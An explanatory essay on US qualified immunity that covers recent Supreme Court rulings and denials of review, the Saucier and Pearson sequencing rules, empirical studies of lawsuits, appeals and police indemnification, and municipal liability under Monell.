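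The majority's point about juries could matter more to later plaintiffs. When an appeals court sends a case to trial, it usually holds only that a jury could find a violation. The jury's verdict then settles that dispute without creating a precedent. If rulings that send cases to trial can't clearly establish the law, plaintiffs lose one of their main sources of precedent. The majority did not go that far, since it relied on several differences together. The appeals judge who had sided with Zorn also accepted that such rulings can count. Still, lawyers defending officers will now cite *Zorn* against any precedent that held only that a jury could find a violation.

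### The Los Angeles shooting

Three months later the Court let a similar argument fail. In April 2020 Daniel Hernandez got out of a crashed truck in Los Angeles with a box cutter and walked towards a police officer, Toni McBride, who repeatedly told him to drop it. She fired three pairs of shots in just over six seconds. The first pair knocked him down, and she fired the second as he started to push himself up. When she fired the third, he was curled up on the ground about 36 feet from her and rolling away, and a shot from that pair killed him.

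Hernandez's family relied on *Zion v. County of Orange* (2017), from the same appeals court. In that case, a man stabbed an officer, and another officer shot him nine times, then ran up and fired nine more rounds into him as he lay on the ground. The court held that a jury could find the second set of shots excessive, because a wounded man who shows no sign of getting up may no longer be a threat. Nguyen wrote for the majority that *Zion* "squarely controls" the Hernandez case.

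Of the eleven judges who heard the case, seven thought a jury could find the last two shots unreasonable, but only six thought the law had been clear. Judge Daniel Collins agreed with the majority on the first question but not the second. He pointed to a footnote in *Zion* suggesting that the wounded man might have dropped his knife, whereas Hernandez still had his. Nguyen replied that nobody had proved the knife was dropped and that the ruling in *Zion* had not depended on it. She added that the officer in *Zion* stood four feet away, where a knife is far more dangerous than at 36 feet.

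The test requires the law to be "beyond debate", so the fact that five of eleven experienced judges disagreed about it looks like good evidence for McBride. But if disagreement among judges were enough for immunity, one stubborn judge could create it by dissenting, and officials would be most protected where judges were most divided.

The city asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. One of its questions, listed in SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Estate of Hernandez*, was whether the appeals court had defined the right too generally. The Court declined on 22 June 2026, and its *Order List* (2026) records that Justices Thomas and Alito would have heard the case. Savage's *Supreme Court says ex-LAPD officer may be sued for excessive force* reports that the family's lawyer, Erwin Chemerinsky, had argued that the appeals court merely left a factual dispute to a jury. A refusal to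 hear a case is not a ruling on the law. *Zion*, like *Amnesty America*, had ended with judges deciding what a jury could find, and the justices did not explain why they corrected one case and not the other.

### Which rulings the Court corrects

In *Smith v. Kind*, Sotomayor accused her colleagues of stepping in when lower courts wrongly deny immunity but not when they wrongly grant it. The outcomes of six cases that reached the Court in 2026 fit her description fairly well.

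| Case | Appeals court | Supreme Court in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Zorn v. Linton*, wristlock at a sit-in | No immunity | Reversed in March |
| *Villarreal v. Alaniz*, arrest of a journalist | Immunity | Declined to hear it in March |
| *Smith v. Scott* | No immunity | Ordered a new look in April because of *Zorn* |
| *Los Angeles v. Estate of Hernandez*, police shooting | No immunity | Declined to hear it in June |
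| *Smith v. Kind*, freezing prison cell | Immunity | Declined to hear it in June |
| Alabama deputy accused of a fatal drunk-driving crash | Immunity | Declined to hear it in October |

The Court set aside two of the three rulings that favoured plaintiffs and none of the three that favoured officials. Law360's *Justices Pass On Fatal Drunk-Driving Qualified Immunity Case* reported the last of those three. These six cases attracted attention, so they aren't a fair sample of the many appeals the Court turns down. Sotomayor's list of rushed reversals also includes *McCarthy v. Hernandez*, which concerned a criminal conviction, not immunity.

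The Court has occasionally acted in plaintiffs' favor, as it did in *Taylor*. In October 2024 it told the appeals court to reconsider the case of the journalist, Priscilla Villarreal. Police in Laredo, Texas, had arrested her for asking an officer to confirm details of two stories, under a law that she says nobody had enforced in 23 years. Howe reports in *Court reverses ruling on qualified immunity, denies review of death-row case* that the appeals court granted immunity again, by ten votes to five, and this time the justices let the decision stand. Sotomayor thought the violation was obvious. Texas argued that "just asking questions" described the right too generally, the same argument that had succeeded in *Zorn*.

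In *White v. Pauly* (2017), the Court said it often corrects denials of immunity because the doctrine matters to society as a whole and because an official who wrongly has to stand trial loses the protection from trial. That explains the urgency, but a plaintiff who wrongly loses on immunity grounds usually has no further chance either.

The Court has also drawn criticism for reversing in *Zorn* summarily, without full written briefs or oral argument. In *Supreme Court summarily closes the courthouse doors again*, Harawa argues that justices should reserve this procedure for obvious mistakes. He expects lower-court judges to learn from such reversals that granting immunity is the safer choice. This is plausible, but he does not measure the effect. In *Smith v. Scott*, a small example of how a summary ruling affects other cases, the Court set aside another decision for a plaintiff because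 of *Zorn*. Three justices would have left that decision in place. *An Unusual GVR With Three Dissenting Votes* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) found such votes to be rare when a new precedent has just appeared.

### How the law can stand still

Because the Court ruled for Zorn without deciding whether he had used too much force, a Vermont officer who does the same thing next year can make the same argument.

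For a few years, courts could not leave open whether an official had violated the Constitution. *Saucier v. Katz* (2001) concerned a military policeman who had shoved a protester into a van. The Supreme Court told judges to decide first whether the official had violated the Constitution, and only then whether the law had been clear. The justices reasoned that the law would never become clear if judges always skipped to the second question.

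Many judges disliked the rule, and the Court made it optional in *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), a suit over a police search of a Utah home. The justices still called the *Saucier* sequence often useful, but it had forced judges to decide hard constitutional questions that could not change who won. Some of these questions depended so heavily on the facts that an answer would not guide later cases, and others had been badly argued by the lawyers. The sequence also meant that officials who were found to have violated the Constitution but owed nothing had to accept the ruling and could not readily appeal it.

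This choice can leave the law unsettled. In a hypothetical case, a sheriff's department buys a loudspeaker that drives people away with painful sound, and deputies aim it at people who peacefully refuse to leave a building. No police force in the region has used one before.

The first person hurt, Ana, loses part of her hearing and sues. The appeals judges find no earlier case about such a device, so they grant immunity without deciding whether the deputies acted lawfully. Ben suffers the same injury a year later and cites Ana's case, but he loses too because the judges in her case never decided whether the conduct was lawful. Carla's trial judge concludes that the practice is unconstitutional but grants immunity because no binding decision had established that when the deputies acted. Nobody appeals, so her case sets no binding precedent. Dev, the fourth victim, can cite three earlier suits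 with the same facts, including Carla's, but he also loses because no binding decision has held the practice unconstitutional.

Under *Saucier*, the judges in Ana's case would have had to answer the first question, whether the practice was lawful. Ana would still have got nothing, because the answer would have come too late for her. If they had held the practice unlawful, Ben could have used their ruling to defeat the defence. If they had held it lawful, all the later victims would have lost, and the department could have said publicly that a court had approved its loudspeaker.

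Nancy Leong found evidence of that second possibility in *The Saucier Qualified Immunity Experiment* (2009), which compared rulings from before and after *Saucier*. Judges decided more constitutional questions when *Saucier* required them to, but this did not expand people's rights, because the additional rulings mostly went against plaintiffs. Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker, in *The New Qualified Immunity* (2015), examined more than 800 appeals court decisions from the years after *Pearson*. Judges still often answered the constitutional question when they could have skipped it, but how often varied between circuits. A plaintiff's chance of finding a precedent may therefore depend partly on where the injury happened.

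The appeals judge Don Willett described the problem in 2018, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Sotomayor Trashes SCOTUS Majority For Cherry-Picking Qualified Immunity Cases To Reverse* (2026): "Plaintiffs must produce precedent even as fewer courts are producing precedent." That fairly describes Dev's position, though Leong's findings suggest that requiring judges to answer the constitutional question would help fewer plaintiffs than Willett's readers might expect. The judges in *Smith v. Kind* answered it when they didn't have to. A later prisoner whom officers leave naked in a freezing cell in that circuit can cite the ruling, unless courts dismiss it as another decision about what a jury could find.

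### Fair notice and judicial caution

Defenders of the test again cite fair warning, which the Supreme Court calls "fair notice". The Court has also written that immunity protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law", which makes the defence sound broad but gives it a moral basis. The argument is strongest for decisions made in seconds. Dissenting in the Los Angeles case, Judge Patrick Bumatay observed that judges can pause and rewind the video while officers have to act in real time.

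The usual reply is that officers don't read law reports. Schwartz studied the training materials of California police agencies and found that officers learn the general standards from a few landmark cases, then practise applying them to situations. They seldom learn the facts of the decisions lawyers later argue over. If so, Zorn would have had the same practical notice whether or not *Amnesty America* contained one more sentence about warnings. A defender of the requirement can answer that fair notice has never required anybody to read the law. Few drivers have read the traffic code, but it would still be wrong to fine them under a section the legislature had not yet passed.

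That answer is less convincing when the case is obvious or the decision is slow. The officers in Green Bay had 23 hours to bring Smith a blanket, and one of them had said he would come back to discuss clothing. They were still protected by a rule designed for an officer facing a man with a blade.

*Pearson* gives the main reasons for judicial caution. Judges who rule on a constitutional question without good arguments before them can make mistakes that bind everyone in the region. The Court also expected constitutional law to develop in criminal trials, suits against cities and requests for court orders, where officials can't plead qualified immunity. This reasoning works well for searches, because criminal defendants constantly challenge evidence that police found. It works less well for force, because a beating seldom produces evidence that anyone wants to exclude from a trial, and someone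 who asks a court to forbid a technique generally has to show that police are likely to use it on that person again.

### Foreseeable harm and conduct already condemned

The deputies had three years' warning that the loudspeaker damaged hearing before they used it on Dev. That warning did not count against their immunity, because the test depends on what binding courts had ruled. Similarly, in *Smith v. Kind*, the appeals court granted the officers immunity even though it thought a jury could find that they had known about the cold and ignored it, which is worse than carelessness.

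If Ana had brought a negligence suit against the private company that made the loudspeaker, the jury would have asked what a careful manufacturer would have learned from testing it on people at close range. The company could not have argued in its defense that no court had yet ruled against such a loudspeaker. Under negligence law, the first victim can win, and the second has a stronger case because the first injury made the danger more obvious.

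Conversely, a principal who suspends a pupil without any hearing breaks a settled constitutional rule, even if nobody could have foreseen an injury to the pupil. Immunity would not protect the principal, though after *Carey v. Piphus* the pupil might recover only a token sum.

The difference matters most when someone tries something new. Under negligence, a firm that introduces an unfamiliar product may have to investigate its dangers, and its duties grow as evidence of harm comes in. An official who introduces an unfamiliar practice is best protected at the start and, unless the violation is obvious, stays protected until a court whose rulings can clearly establish the law rules the practice unlawful. If lawmakers gave AI developers the same defence, a victim would need an earlier ruling about a similar system. Eleven years passed between Linton's arrest and the Supreme Court's ruling, and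 a developer may replace its model many times in such a period.

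## What the immunity does to lawsuits

In 2015 the appeals judge Stephen Reinhardt wrote that because of the Supreme Court's immunity rulings, people whose rights officials had violated often lacked "any means of enforcing those rights". Three specialists in Section 1983 suits had already published a survey of the doctrine titled *Not Much Hope Left for Plaintiffs*. Schwartz quoted both in *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017) and pointed out that little was known about how the doctrine affected ordinary suits. The Supreme Court's own cases had shaped much of the doctrine's reputation, and Reinert thinks those cases are even less representative than the phrase "tip of the iceberg" would suggest.

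Researchers have since studied what happens to ordinary suits, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, immunity ended about 3% of suits against police. In another, officials won outright in 59% of the appeals that involved an immunity defence.

### Raising the defence before trial

An official can first raise immunity in a motion to dismiss, before discovery begins. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they describe a violation of clearly established law. If they do, discovery goes ahead, and the official can try again with a motion for summary judgment, as Sergeant Zorn did. If that fails, the official can still raise the defence at trial.

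In federal court, someone who loses a ruling before trial must normally wait until the case is over to appeal. In *Mitchell v. Forsyth* (1985), the Supreme Court made an exception by letting officials who are refused immunity appeal at once. This interlocutory appeal, taken before trial, usually halts the case while the higher court decides. The Court reasoned that immunity is a right not to stand trial, and that an official wrongly put through a trial has lost that right for good. As Schwartz points out, only the aim of sparing officials the lawsuit itself can justify this exception. If immunity protected only their money, they could appeal after the trial and before anybody paid.

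Plaintiffs have no equivalent right. If a judge grants immunity to one officer and lets the claims against another continue, the plaintiff generally has to wait until the final judgment to challenge the grant.

The Court narrowed the exception in *Johnson v. Jones* (1995). An official may immediately appeal the question of whether the law was clear, but not whether the evidence leaves a factual dispute for a jury. So an officer can appeal immediately by arguing that no earlier decision prohibited a wristlock, but not by arguing that he never touched the plaintiff's wrist. Lawyers still disagree about which appeals qualify. In a November brief, the advocacy group Public Justice (2025) argued that immunity appeals had "flooded the courts" and asked judges to dismiss one that, in its view, depended on the officials' version of the facts.

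An official can use the right to appeal before trial more than once. *Unaccountable* (Tiezzi, McNamara and Pohl, 2024), a study for the Institute for Justice, describes two men in Nevada who sued a government administrator in 2007 for stealing from their dead father. The administrator claimed immunity and moved to dismiss. He lost and appealed, which stopped the suit for two and a half years until he lost the appeal in 2011. He claimed immunity again at summary judgment, lost, appealed, and lost that appeal in 2015. A jury then awarded the men $2.1 million. He appealed a third time and lost in 2018, and the men collected in 2019, twelve years after they sued. The Institute presumably chose the case for its length, but the two appeals before trial could not have happened without *Mitchell*.

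### What happened to 1,183 suits

Most earlier research relied on opinions in the legal database Westlaw. That method misses every suit in which nobody raised immunity and every motion that a judge decided without a published explanation. Schwartz instead read dockets, the courts' running lists of filings and rulings. She examined the complaints in 3,748 federal civil rights cases from 2011 and 2012 and kept the 1,183 that civilians had brought against state and local police. The cases came from five federal districts in southern Texas, central Florida, northern Ohio, eastern Pennsylvania and northern California, where she expected judges to differ in how they treated the defence. Fewer than half of the immunity rulings she found were on Westlaw.

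Officers could not raise immunity in 204 of the suits, either because the plaintiff had sued only a city or asked only for a court order, or because the judge threw out the complaint before any officer had to respond. Officers raised immunity in 368 of the remaining 979 suits, and it ended 38 of them. Seven were dismissed on the complaint alone (0.6% of all suits filed), and 31 ended at summary judgment (2.6%), including four in which an appeals court overruled the trial judge.

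| Suits counted | Number | Share that immunity ended |
|---|---|---|
| All suits filed | 1,183 | 3.2% |
| Suits in which an officer could raise immunity | 979 | 3.9% |
| Suits in which an officer did raise it | 368 | 10.3% |

An officer's lawyer deciding whether to file a motion would want the last figure. Schwartz prefers the first because officials can also be drawn into suits where they have no immunity, for example as witnesses in a case against their city.

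Her way of counting keeps all three figures low. She left out rulings in which the judge found no constitutional violation, or granted immunity only as a second reason for a decision that stood without it. The officer would have won those cases anyway. A defender of the doctrine could reply that an officer who pleads immunity and escapes the suit gets the protection the Court promised, whatever the judge's reason. Including those cases raises the total from 38 to 71, which is 6% of all the suits and nearly a fifth of those in which an officer raised the defence.

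In the dockets Schwartz studied, judges denied 31.6% of 440 immunity motions and granted only 17.9% on immunity grounds, wholly or in part. They decided most of the others for different reasons, or never decided them because the case ended first. Earlier studies had found a similar rate of denials, 14% to 32% of trial and appeals court decisions, which readers mistakenly took to mean that officials usually got immunity.

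The defence ended so few suits partly because immunity is a legal question that usually depends on disputed facts. In one of the Florida cases, the judge couldn't grant it without knowing whether a man's "stance, demeanor and facial expression" had justified the use of a Taser, which was for a jury to decide. Plaintiffs also protect themselves by adding claims that immunity can't defeat. In about 96% of the 979 suits, they also sued a city, and cities have no qualified immunity. Judges granted 53 motions in full on immunity grounds, but in 19 of those instances some part of the case continued.

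Since 2009, the Supreme Court has described the "driving force" behind qualified immunity as the wish to end weak claims before discovery. These results fit poorly with that rationale, because immunity did this only seven times in two years across five districts.

Schwartz acknowledges the study's limits. It covers only police, only federal courts and only the formal reason a case ended. Immunity ended 9.2% of the suits in southern Texas and 1% of those in eastern Pennsylvania, so another five districts might have given a different average. The plaintiffs also sued before several of the Supreme Court rulings that demanded closer factual matches with past cases. But Reinert had earlier found much the same in suits against federal officials, where courts dismissed 5 of 244 complaints on the basis of immunity. Schwartz is a leading critic of the doctrine and argues that the Court should change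 it, but her numbers are easier to trust because they contradict what many of her fellow critics claim.

### The suits that lawyers turn away

Dockets include only the suits that people file, and few people file one. According to a Justice Department survey, police used force on about 664,000 people in 2002. Most of them thought the police had acted improperly, but only about 7,400 sued. Nielson and Walker, who defend the doctrine, have suggested that its main influence "could be in discouraging plaintiffs" from suing. If it discourages weak suits, the low figures from the dockets would be a sign of success.

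Schwartz (2020), in *Qualified Immunity's Selection Effects*, tested this idea by asking the lawyers. Most of them take these cases for a share of whatever the client wins, so in theory a lawyer accepts a case when

p × f × J ≥ C

where p is the chance of winning, f the lawyer's share, J the likely award and C the cost of the litigation. Suppose a man whose arm an officer broke could expect $300,000, with a one-third share for his lawyer and an even chance of winning. The case is worth $50,000 to the lawyer, who will take it if it costs $40,000 to run. Now suppose that immunity cuts the chance of winning to 40% and that an interlocutory appeal would push the cost to $55,000. The case is worth $40,000 and the lawyer declines it, although the arm is just as broken. The formula is a simplification, since a court can order the losing side to pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees, and some lawyers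 work for nothing.

Schwartz surveyed 94 lawyers who had represented plaintiffs in the 1,183 suits she studied, and interviewed 35 of them. She concluded that immunity almost certainly makes these cases riskier and more expensive. A lawyer has to answer each motion, keep up with a difficult body of law and be able to argue appeals as well as trials, while witnesses forget what they saw. Yet 24 of the 35 said that immunity rarely or never led them to refuse a case. Some found it too unpredictable to plan around. Others added claims that immunity didn't cover, or thought the cause was worth the risk.

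The remaining lawyers did turn cases away because of immunity. They did so when the likely award was too small to pay for litigating the defense or when no court had yet ruled the same conduct unlawful, not because they thought the officer had acted lawfully. One lawyer had stopped bringing Section 1983 suits altogether.

Schwartz infers that immunity reduces the number of suits without removing the "insubstantial" ones, under any plausible meaning of that word. This is convincing for the cases that lawyers refused because of cost. A broken wrist that healed in six weeks may result from a flagrant violation, but the damages may not cover the cost of an appeal. The inference is less convincing for claims without a precedent. The Supreme Court has used "insubstantial" for frivolous suits, but its line about "the plainly incompetent" implies that immunity should stop many more. On that broader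 view, a lawyer who refuses a client because no earlier decision matches is turning away a suit that immunity is meant to stop. The disagreement is then about whether such claims deserve a hearing, which interviews can't settle.

Her sample probably makes immunity look less discouraging than it is, as she acknowledges. Every lawyer in it had appeared in at least one of the suits, so anyone who had given up this work before 2011 was missing. Lawyers who sued federal officials had earlier told Reinert that immunity played "a substantial role at the screening stage". Interviews with lawyers also can't show how many people who never sued would have done so without the doctrine. They may have lacked a provable injury or not wanted to spend years in a dispute with the police.

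### What happens on appeal

Tiezzi and colleagues searched Westlaw for every federal appeals opinion from 2010 to 2020 that contained the words "qualified immunity" and found 7,173. People with legal training coded 791 of these by hand, and the researchers used most of that sample to build software that classified the rest. On a separate set of opinions, the software identified the winner correctly 96% of the time. It found 5,526 appeals in which immunity was at issue.

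Officials won outright in 59% of those appeals and plaintiffs in 24%, and the rest had mixed results. These figures count wins on any ground, including rulings that no violation had occurred. Courts granted immunity in 54% of the appeals and denied it in 26%. The rest were mixed or decided on another basis.

Who appealed matters more than the overall win rate. Plaintiffs who had lost before the trial judge brought 61% of the appeals and won outright in only 8% of them. Officials who had lost before the trial judge won outright in 33% of their appeals. By these figures, about three-quarters of the officials' victories left in place a ruling they had already won.

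Still, the gap between 8% and 33% needs an explanation. Reinert (2023), in *Asymmetric review of qualified immunity appeals*, examined more than 4,000 appellate decisions from 2004 to 2015 and found the same imbalance, with appeals courts reversing denials of immunity far more often than grants. This may be partly because officials choose their appeals carefully, while many plaintiffs have no lawyer to tell them their appeal is hopeless. But Reinert also found that the imbalance correlated with the usual indicators of judges' ideology, which the strength of the cases alone would not readily explain.

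Results also depended on where the appeal was heard.

| Appeals court | Officials won outright | Plaintiffs won outright | Plaintiffs' success when appealing a loss | Officials' success when appealing a loss | Plaintiffs without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit (Maryland to South Carolina) | 42% | 34% | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | 72% | 16% | 4% | 40% | 33% |
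| Sixth Circuit (Michigan to Tennessee) | 47% | 34% | 12% | 23% | 9% |
| All circuits | 59% | 24% | 8% | 33% | 20% |

Tiezzi and colleagues treat this variation as a sign that immunity protects people's rights arbitrarily. Some of it comes from the mix of cases. In the Fifth Circuit, a third of the plaintiffs had no lawyer, and plaintiffs who had already lost brought 70% of the appeals, compared with 49% in the Sixth. But the Fifth Circuit was also harder on plaintiffs in appeals of the same kind, so the mix can't explain all of the variation. Tiezzi and colleagues make a stronger point about publication. In most circuits only a published opinion can clearly establish law, and the Eleventh Circuit published 17% of its immunity opinions while the First published 86%. A plaintiff in Florida, which is in the Eleventh Circuit, may have no precedent to cite because the judges who decided a matching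 case chose not to publish their opinion.

Nearly 2,000 of the appeals were interlocutory, or 96% of all the appeals that officials brought. The civil rights lawyer David Maxted, who found a share of 95% in the Tenth Circuit between 2017 and 2020, calls this the "weaponization" of the right to appeal. The percentage is weak evidence for that charge, because few suits reach a trial and an official who wants to appeal a denial will nearly always do so beforehand. A better measure is how often officials appeal when they can. In the docket study, they did so after 41 of 189 rulings, or about one in five. However, Tiezzi and colleagues report that courts dismissed 11% of the interlocutory appeals because they raised questions outside the appeals courts' authority. Those appeals could not have succeeded, but they delayed the plaintiffs' cases.

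The typical suit in their data had lasted three years and two months by the time the court decided the appeal, 23% longer than the typical federal civil suit that reached the same point. Interlocutory appeals are a likely cause, though suits against governments may be slow for other reasons too. Courts also decided more immunity appeals over time, about 458 a year up to 2015 and 555 a year after that, while civil appeals in general fell by a tenth.

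The researchers want courts or Congress to abolish qualified immunity, and their employer represents several of the plaintiffs whose stories they tell. They describe their method in detail and have put their data online, so their counts are easy to check. Their inference from those counts is weaker. They had no comparable group of appeals without immunity, and they concede that suing a government is hard anyway, so their data alone can't show how many of the losing plaintiffs would have won without the defence.

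### Why the two counts differ

The suits in the docket study show how both sets of figures can be true. The 1,183 suits produced only 67 immunity appeals. The parties withdrew 23 of those, presumably often because they had settled, and one was still pending. Of the 43 that courts decided, officials won 22, plaintiffs won 18 and three had mixed results. Officials therefore won 51% of the decided appeals, not far from the Institute's 59%, even though immunity ended only 3.2% of the suits.

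An appeal over immunity happens only if an official raises the defence, a judge rules on it, and the loser thinks the ruling worth contesting. Each step removes suits in which the defence made no formal difference, such as those that a city settled early or a judge dismissed for lack of evidence. Immunity is the main issue in the few suits that remain, so someone who studied only appeals would conclude that the doctrine dominates civil rights litigation. But appeals courts also produce the precedents on which later plaintiffs depend, so a study of the dockets alone could miss the doctrine's influence on the law.

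The docket study's sample is also filtered, because it begins after lawyers have turned clients away. Its 3.2% therefore leaves out any suits that immunity prevented, and nobody knows how many such suits there are. This omission is also why critics can't simply add the two findings together.

### How plaintiffs fare

Research on civil rights suits usually counts a settlement, a voluntary dismissal or a favourable verdict as a success. By that definition, plaintiffs succeeded in 57.7% of the suits that Schwartz studied. The definition is generous, because a plaintiff who drops a case may get nothing, but settlements alone account for 41%. It is therefore wrong to call success "nearly impossible" for people who sue the police. That description could be closer to the truth for people who can't find a lawyer, but there is much less evidence about them.

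Very few of the successes came from juries. Of the 77 suits in the study that ended in a verdict, officers won 67, plaintiffs won seven, and three were split. Immunity probably explains little of this. *Qualified Immunity at Trial* (Reinert 2018) found that judges rarely asked juries about immunity, although it was a powerful barrier to plaintiffs when they did.

Abolishing immunity might not help many losing plaintiffs win. In a guest post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Schwartz reviewed the suits that had ended without payment and concluded that most of those plaintiffs would have done no better without immunity. Many had no lawyer, and people who represent themselves usually lose whether or not an official raises immunity.

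Immunity can lower settlements, so the claim that it hardly matters also goes too far. An officer who might win on appeal, or at least delay the trial by a year, can offer less to settle. In the docket study, 75 immunity motions were still undecided when the case ended, and some of those plaintiffs may have accepted a low offer to avoid the risk of losing. Neither study measured settlement amounts, so this effect could be large or small.

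Immunity also decides the outcome of some lawsuits. Anthony Novak of Parma, Ohio, put up a Facebook page that parodied the local police department and took it down after twelve hours. Nearly a month later, officers got a warrant and arrested him. He spent four days in jail, and a jury acquitted him. When he sued, the appeals court first refused the officers immunity but later granted it. It did so because Novak had deleted comments that called his page a fake and had copied the department's warning about it, and he could cite no earlier case holding that this was protected speech.

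Novak's case is more typical of immunity appeals than a police shooting is. According to Tiezzi and colleagues, only 23% of the appeals concerned police accused of excessive force, and in 21% the defendants were neither police nor prison staff but people such as mayors, social workers and university officials. In a sample of 125 appeals about free speech, religion and similar rights, 59% of the plaintiffs alleged that officials had retaliated against them after having time to think. Officials who had lost before the trial judge won outright in 34% of the appeals involving such rights, compared with 23% of those about force. Tiezzi and colleagues can't prove that immunity caused the difference, but they plausibly suggest that disputes over speech vary more than disputes over force, so a plaintiff is less likely to find an earlier case that matches. If they are right, the doctrine gives more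 protection to officials who planned their actions than to officers who had seconds to decide.

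## Who pays, and what happened where states removed the defence

A plaintiff who defeats the immunity defence and wins at trial usually has a judgment against a police officer, whose salary would seldom cover a large one. The Supreme Court's fear that lawsuits would make officials timid rests partly on the assumption that officials pay these judgments themselves, which hardly anyone checked for a long time. Two older studies of court files, from Connecticut and southern California, found almost no officers who had paid, but some scholars doubted that cities would pay for an officer they had dismissed or prosecuted.

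### Whose money plaintiffs receive

In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) studied how often police officers went without indemnification, which is payment by an employer or insurer of damages awarded against an individual. She sent public records requests to the 70 largest law enforcement agencies in the United States and to 70 smaller ones, covering settlements and judgments from 2006 to 2011. After more than a year, she had usable answers for 44 of the large agencies and 37 of the smaller ones, which together employed about a fifth of American police officers.

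In the large agencies, plaintiffs received about $735 million in about 9,225 civil rights cases. Officers contributed in about 0.41% of those cases and paid at most $171,300 in total, about 0.02% of the money. Nearly all the contributors were New York officers, who typically paid about $2,000. The largest single contribution was $25,000, from an officer in Cleveland. None of the 8,141 officers in the smaller agencies paid anything. Governments paid even for officers they had fired, and even where a statute or policy prohibited it.

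Nineteen of the large agencies kept no formal records of these decisions and relied on staff members' memories, and Schwartz could not check much of what the agencies told her. She argues that staff would remember something so unusual, and that the figures would have to be wrong by at least a factor of ten to change her conclusion. She is right about the money, since ten times the officers' share would still be only 0.2%.

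A more serious limitation is that Schwartz counted only money that plaintiffs received, so a judgment that nobody pays adds nothing to the officers' share. When an officer paid nothing, the city may have paid, or the plaintiff may have gone unpaid. El Paso was one of the 44 large agencies and reported no contributions by officers, yet *Municipal Immunity* (2023) cites a lawyer who told Schwartz that the city doesn't indemnify its officers. Lawyers told her the same about Memphis and about Harris County, Texas, while Houston pays at most $100,000 per officer. In Philadelphia, Arsene Pierre won $17,500 in arbitration against an off-duty officer whom he accused of choking him. The city refused to pay and the officer had gone bankrupt, so Pierre settled for $7,500, which he never collected.

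### What is left of the argument from ruin

Officers in most of these places did not need qualified immunity to protect their savings. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1997, when it denied the immunity to private prison guards partly because their employers' insurance made indemnification more likely.

Schwartz acknowledges that officers may dread lawsuits for other reasons. A city may not decide whether to pay until the case is over. A pending suit can complicate a loan application, and document requests and depositions take time. The law professor John Jeffries, who taught police at the FBI Academy, was struck by how much they hated being sued even when they were sure they would never pay.

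There is only weak evidence that fear of being sued changes what officers do. In a survey of fifty Pennsylvania officers, most thought that lawsuits deterred police, but at least 87% in each type of agency said that being sued was not among their top ten thoughts when they stopped a car or dealt with somebody in person. Researchers who watched thousands of encounters found that officers who had been sued were more aggressive than those who had not, though this may only be because aggressive officers attract lawsuits. A defender of qualified immunity could also say that officers are calm because immunity protects them. Schwartz replies that the Court wanted to prevent excessive caution, and that these officers seem to feel hardly any.

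Officers can also use the threat of financial ruin as a tactic to reduce damages, even when their agency will pay. In a California case, a jury awarded more than $4 million in punitive damages against two highway patrol officers. Their lawyer told the plaintiff's lawyer that the agency had decided to cover the award. On appeal, the officers still argued that the jury should have considered their finances, and the court cut the award to $55,000, partly on the ground that the full sum would ruin them. The case then settled for $2 million, all of which the agency paid.

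Defenders' better reply concerns the employer's budget. In *Qualified Immunity and Federalism* (2021), Nielson and Walker argue that states promised to indemnify their officers on the understanding that federal immunity would exist. If courts abolished it, that promise would cost the states more. Schwartz had conceded in 2014 that cities facing higher costs might indemnify fewer officers. In *Qualified Immunity and Federalism All the Way Down* (2021), Schwartz points out that the argument assumes that immunity is a powerful shield, and that abolishing it would increase suits and payouts enough to cause upheaval. The docket study, in which immunity ended 3.2% of suits, counts against the first assumption. Colorado and New Mexico have since tested the second.

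### What a city has to answer for

Even if cities nearly always pay, a victim's ability to sue the city directly matters when the city refuses to pay or the officer has immunity.

The Supreme Court first allowed Section 1983 suits against cities in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), which concerned a New York City rule that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave. But it held that a city owes damages only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employs the person responsible. The Court relied on Congress's rejection in 1871 of an amendment that would have made local governments pay for certain harms. As Justice Breyer later objected, that amendment concerned harm done by private citizens, not by the government's own employees.

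Two years later, in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980), the Court held by five votes to four that cities have no qualified immunity. The majority thought the prospect of damages would encourage policymakers to adopt rules that prevent violations, including those that result from several officials each acting in good faith. The dissenters feared "ruinous judgments" against local governments. Under the two decisions, a city can't argue that the law was unclear, but the victim has to prove much more against it than against an officer.

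A written policy like New York's is fairly easy to prove, but no city tells its police to use excessive force. Victims of police violence therefore usually allege an unwritten custom, or a failure to train officers that amounts to "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. They generally need evidence of earlier, similar violations, and the Supreme Court reads "similar" strictly. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), New Orleans prosecutors had withheld evidence from a defendant. Courts had overturned four convictions in the previous ten years because the same office withheld evidence, but the justices held that these did not show a need for training because they involved a different type of evidence. So a plaintiff who sues a city can also lose for lack of a close enough match, in this case to past misconduct rather than past rulings.

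Schwartz returned to her 1,183 suits to see how claims against local governments fared. The governments challenged these claims under *Monell* in 514 of the 955 suits where they could. Judges rejected about 17% of these motions, wholly or in part, compared with 37.5% of the motions in which officers claimed qualified immunity. Only 19 of the claims against governments reached trial. Plaintiffs won three, and an appeals court reversed one of those. Schwartz concludes that critics have exaggerated the harm that qualified immunity does and overlooked *Monell*, the greater obstacle. Her figures support this for suits that were filed, but many plaintiffs put little effort into the claim against the city when they expected it to pay on the officer's behalf anyway.

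### Losing to both

In March 2017 police in Euclid, Ohio, found 23-year-old Luke Stewart asleep in his car and tried to pull him out. He drove off, and Officer Matthew Rhodes jumped into the passenger seat. Rhodes punched him, shocked him six times with a Taser and, once the car had stopped, shot him dead. Stewart was unarmed. The appeals court considered the shooting unreasonable but gave Rhodes immunity, because in its earlier cases the officers had fired from outside the car.

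The court then threw out the claim against the city too. Euclid's police routinely removed people from cars, but the department gave them no guidance on how to do it. Its training on force had included a cartoon of an officer beating someone on the ground. The judges called the training "inappropriate and tasteless", but reasoned that a city can't be deliberately indifferent to a right that was not clearly established. Less than two months earlier, the same court had let Lamar Wright pursue his claim against the city over the same training. Officers had pepper-sprayed and tased Wright as he got out of his car slowly because of a colostomy bag. Precedent had clearly established the right in his case, so the officers had no immunity from which the city could benefit.

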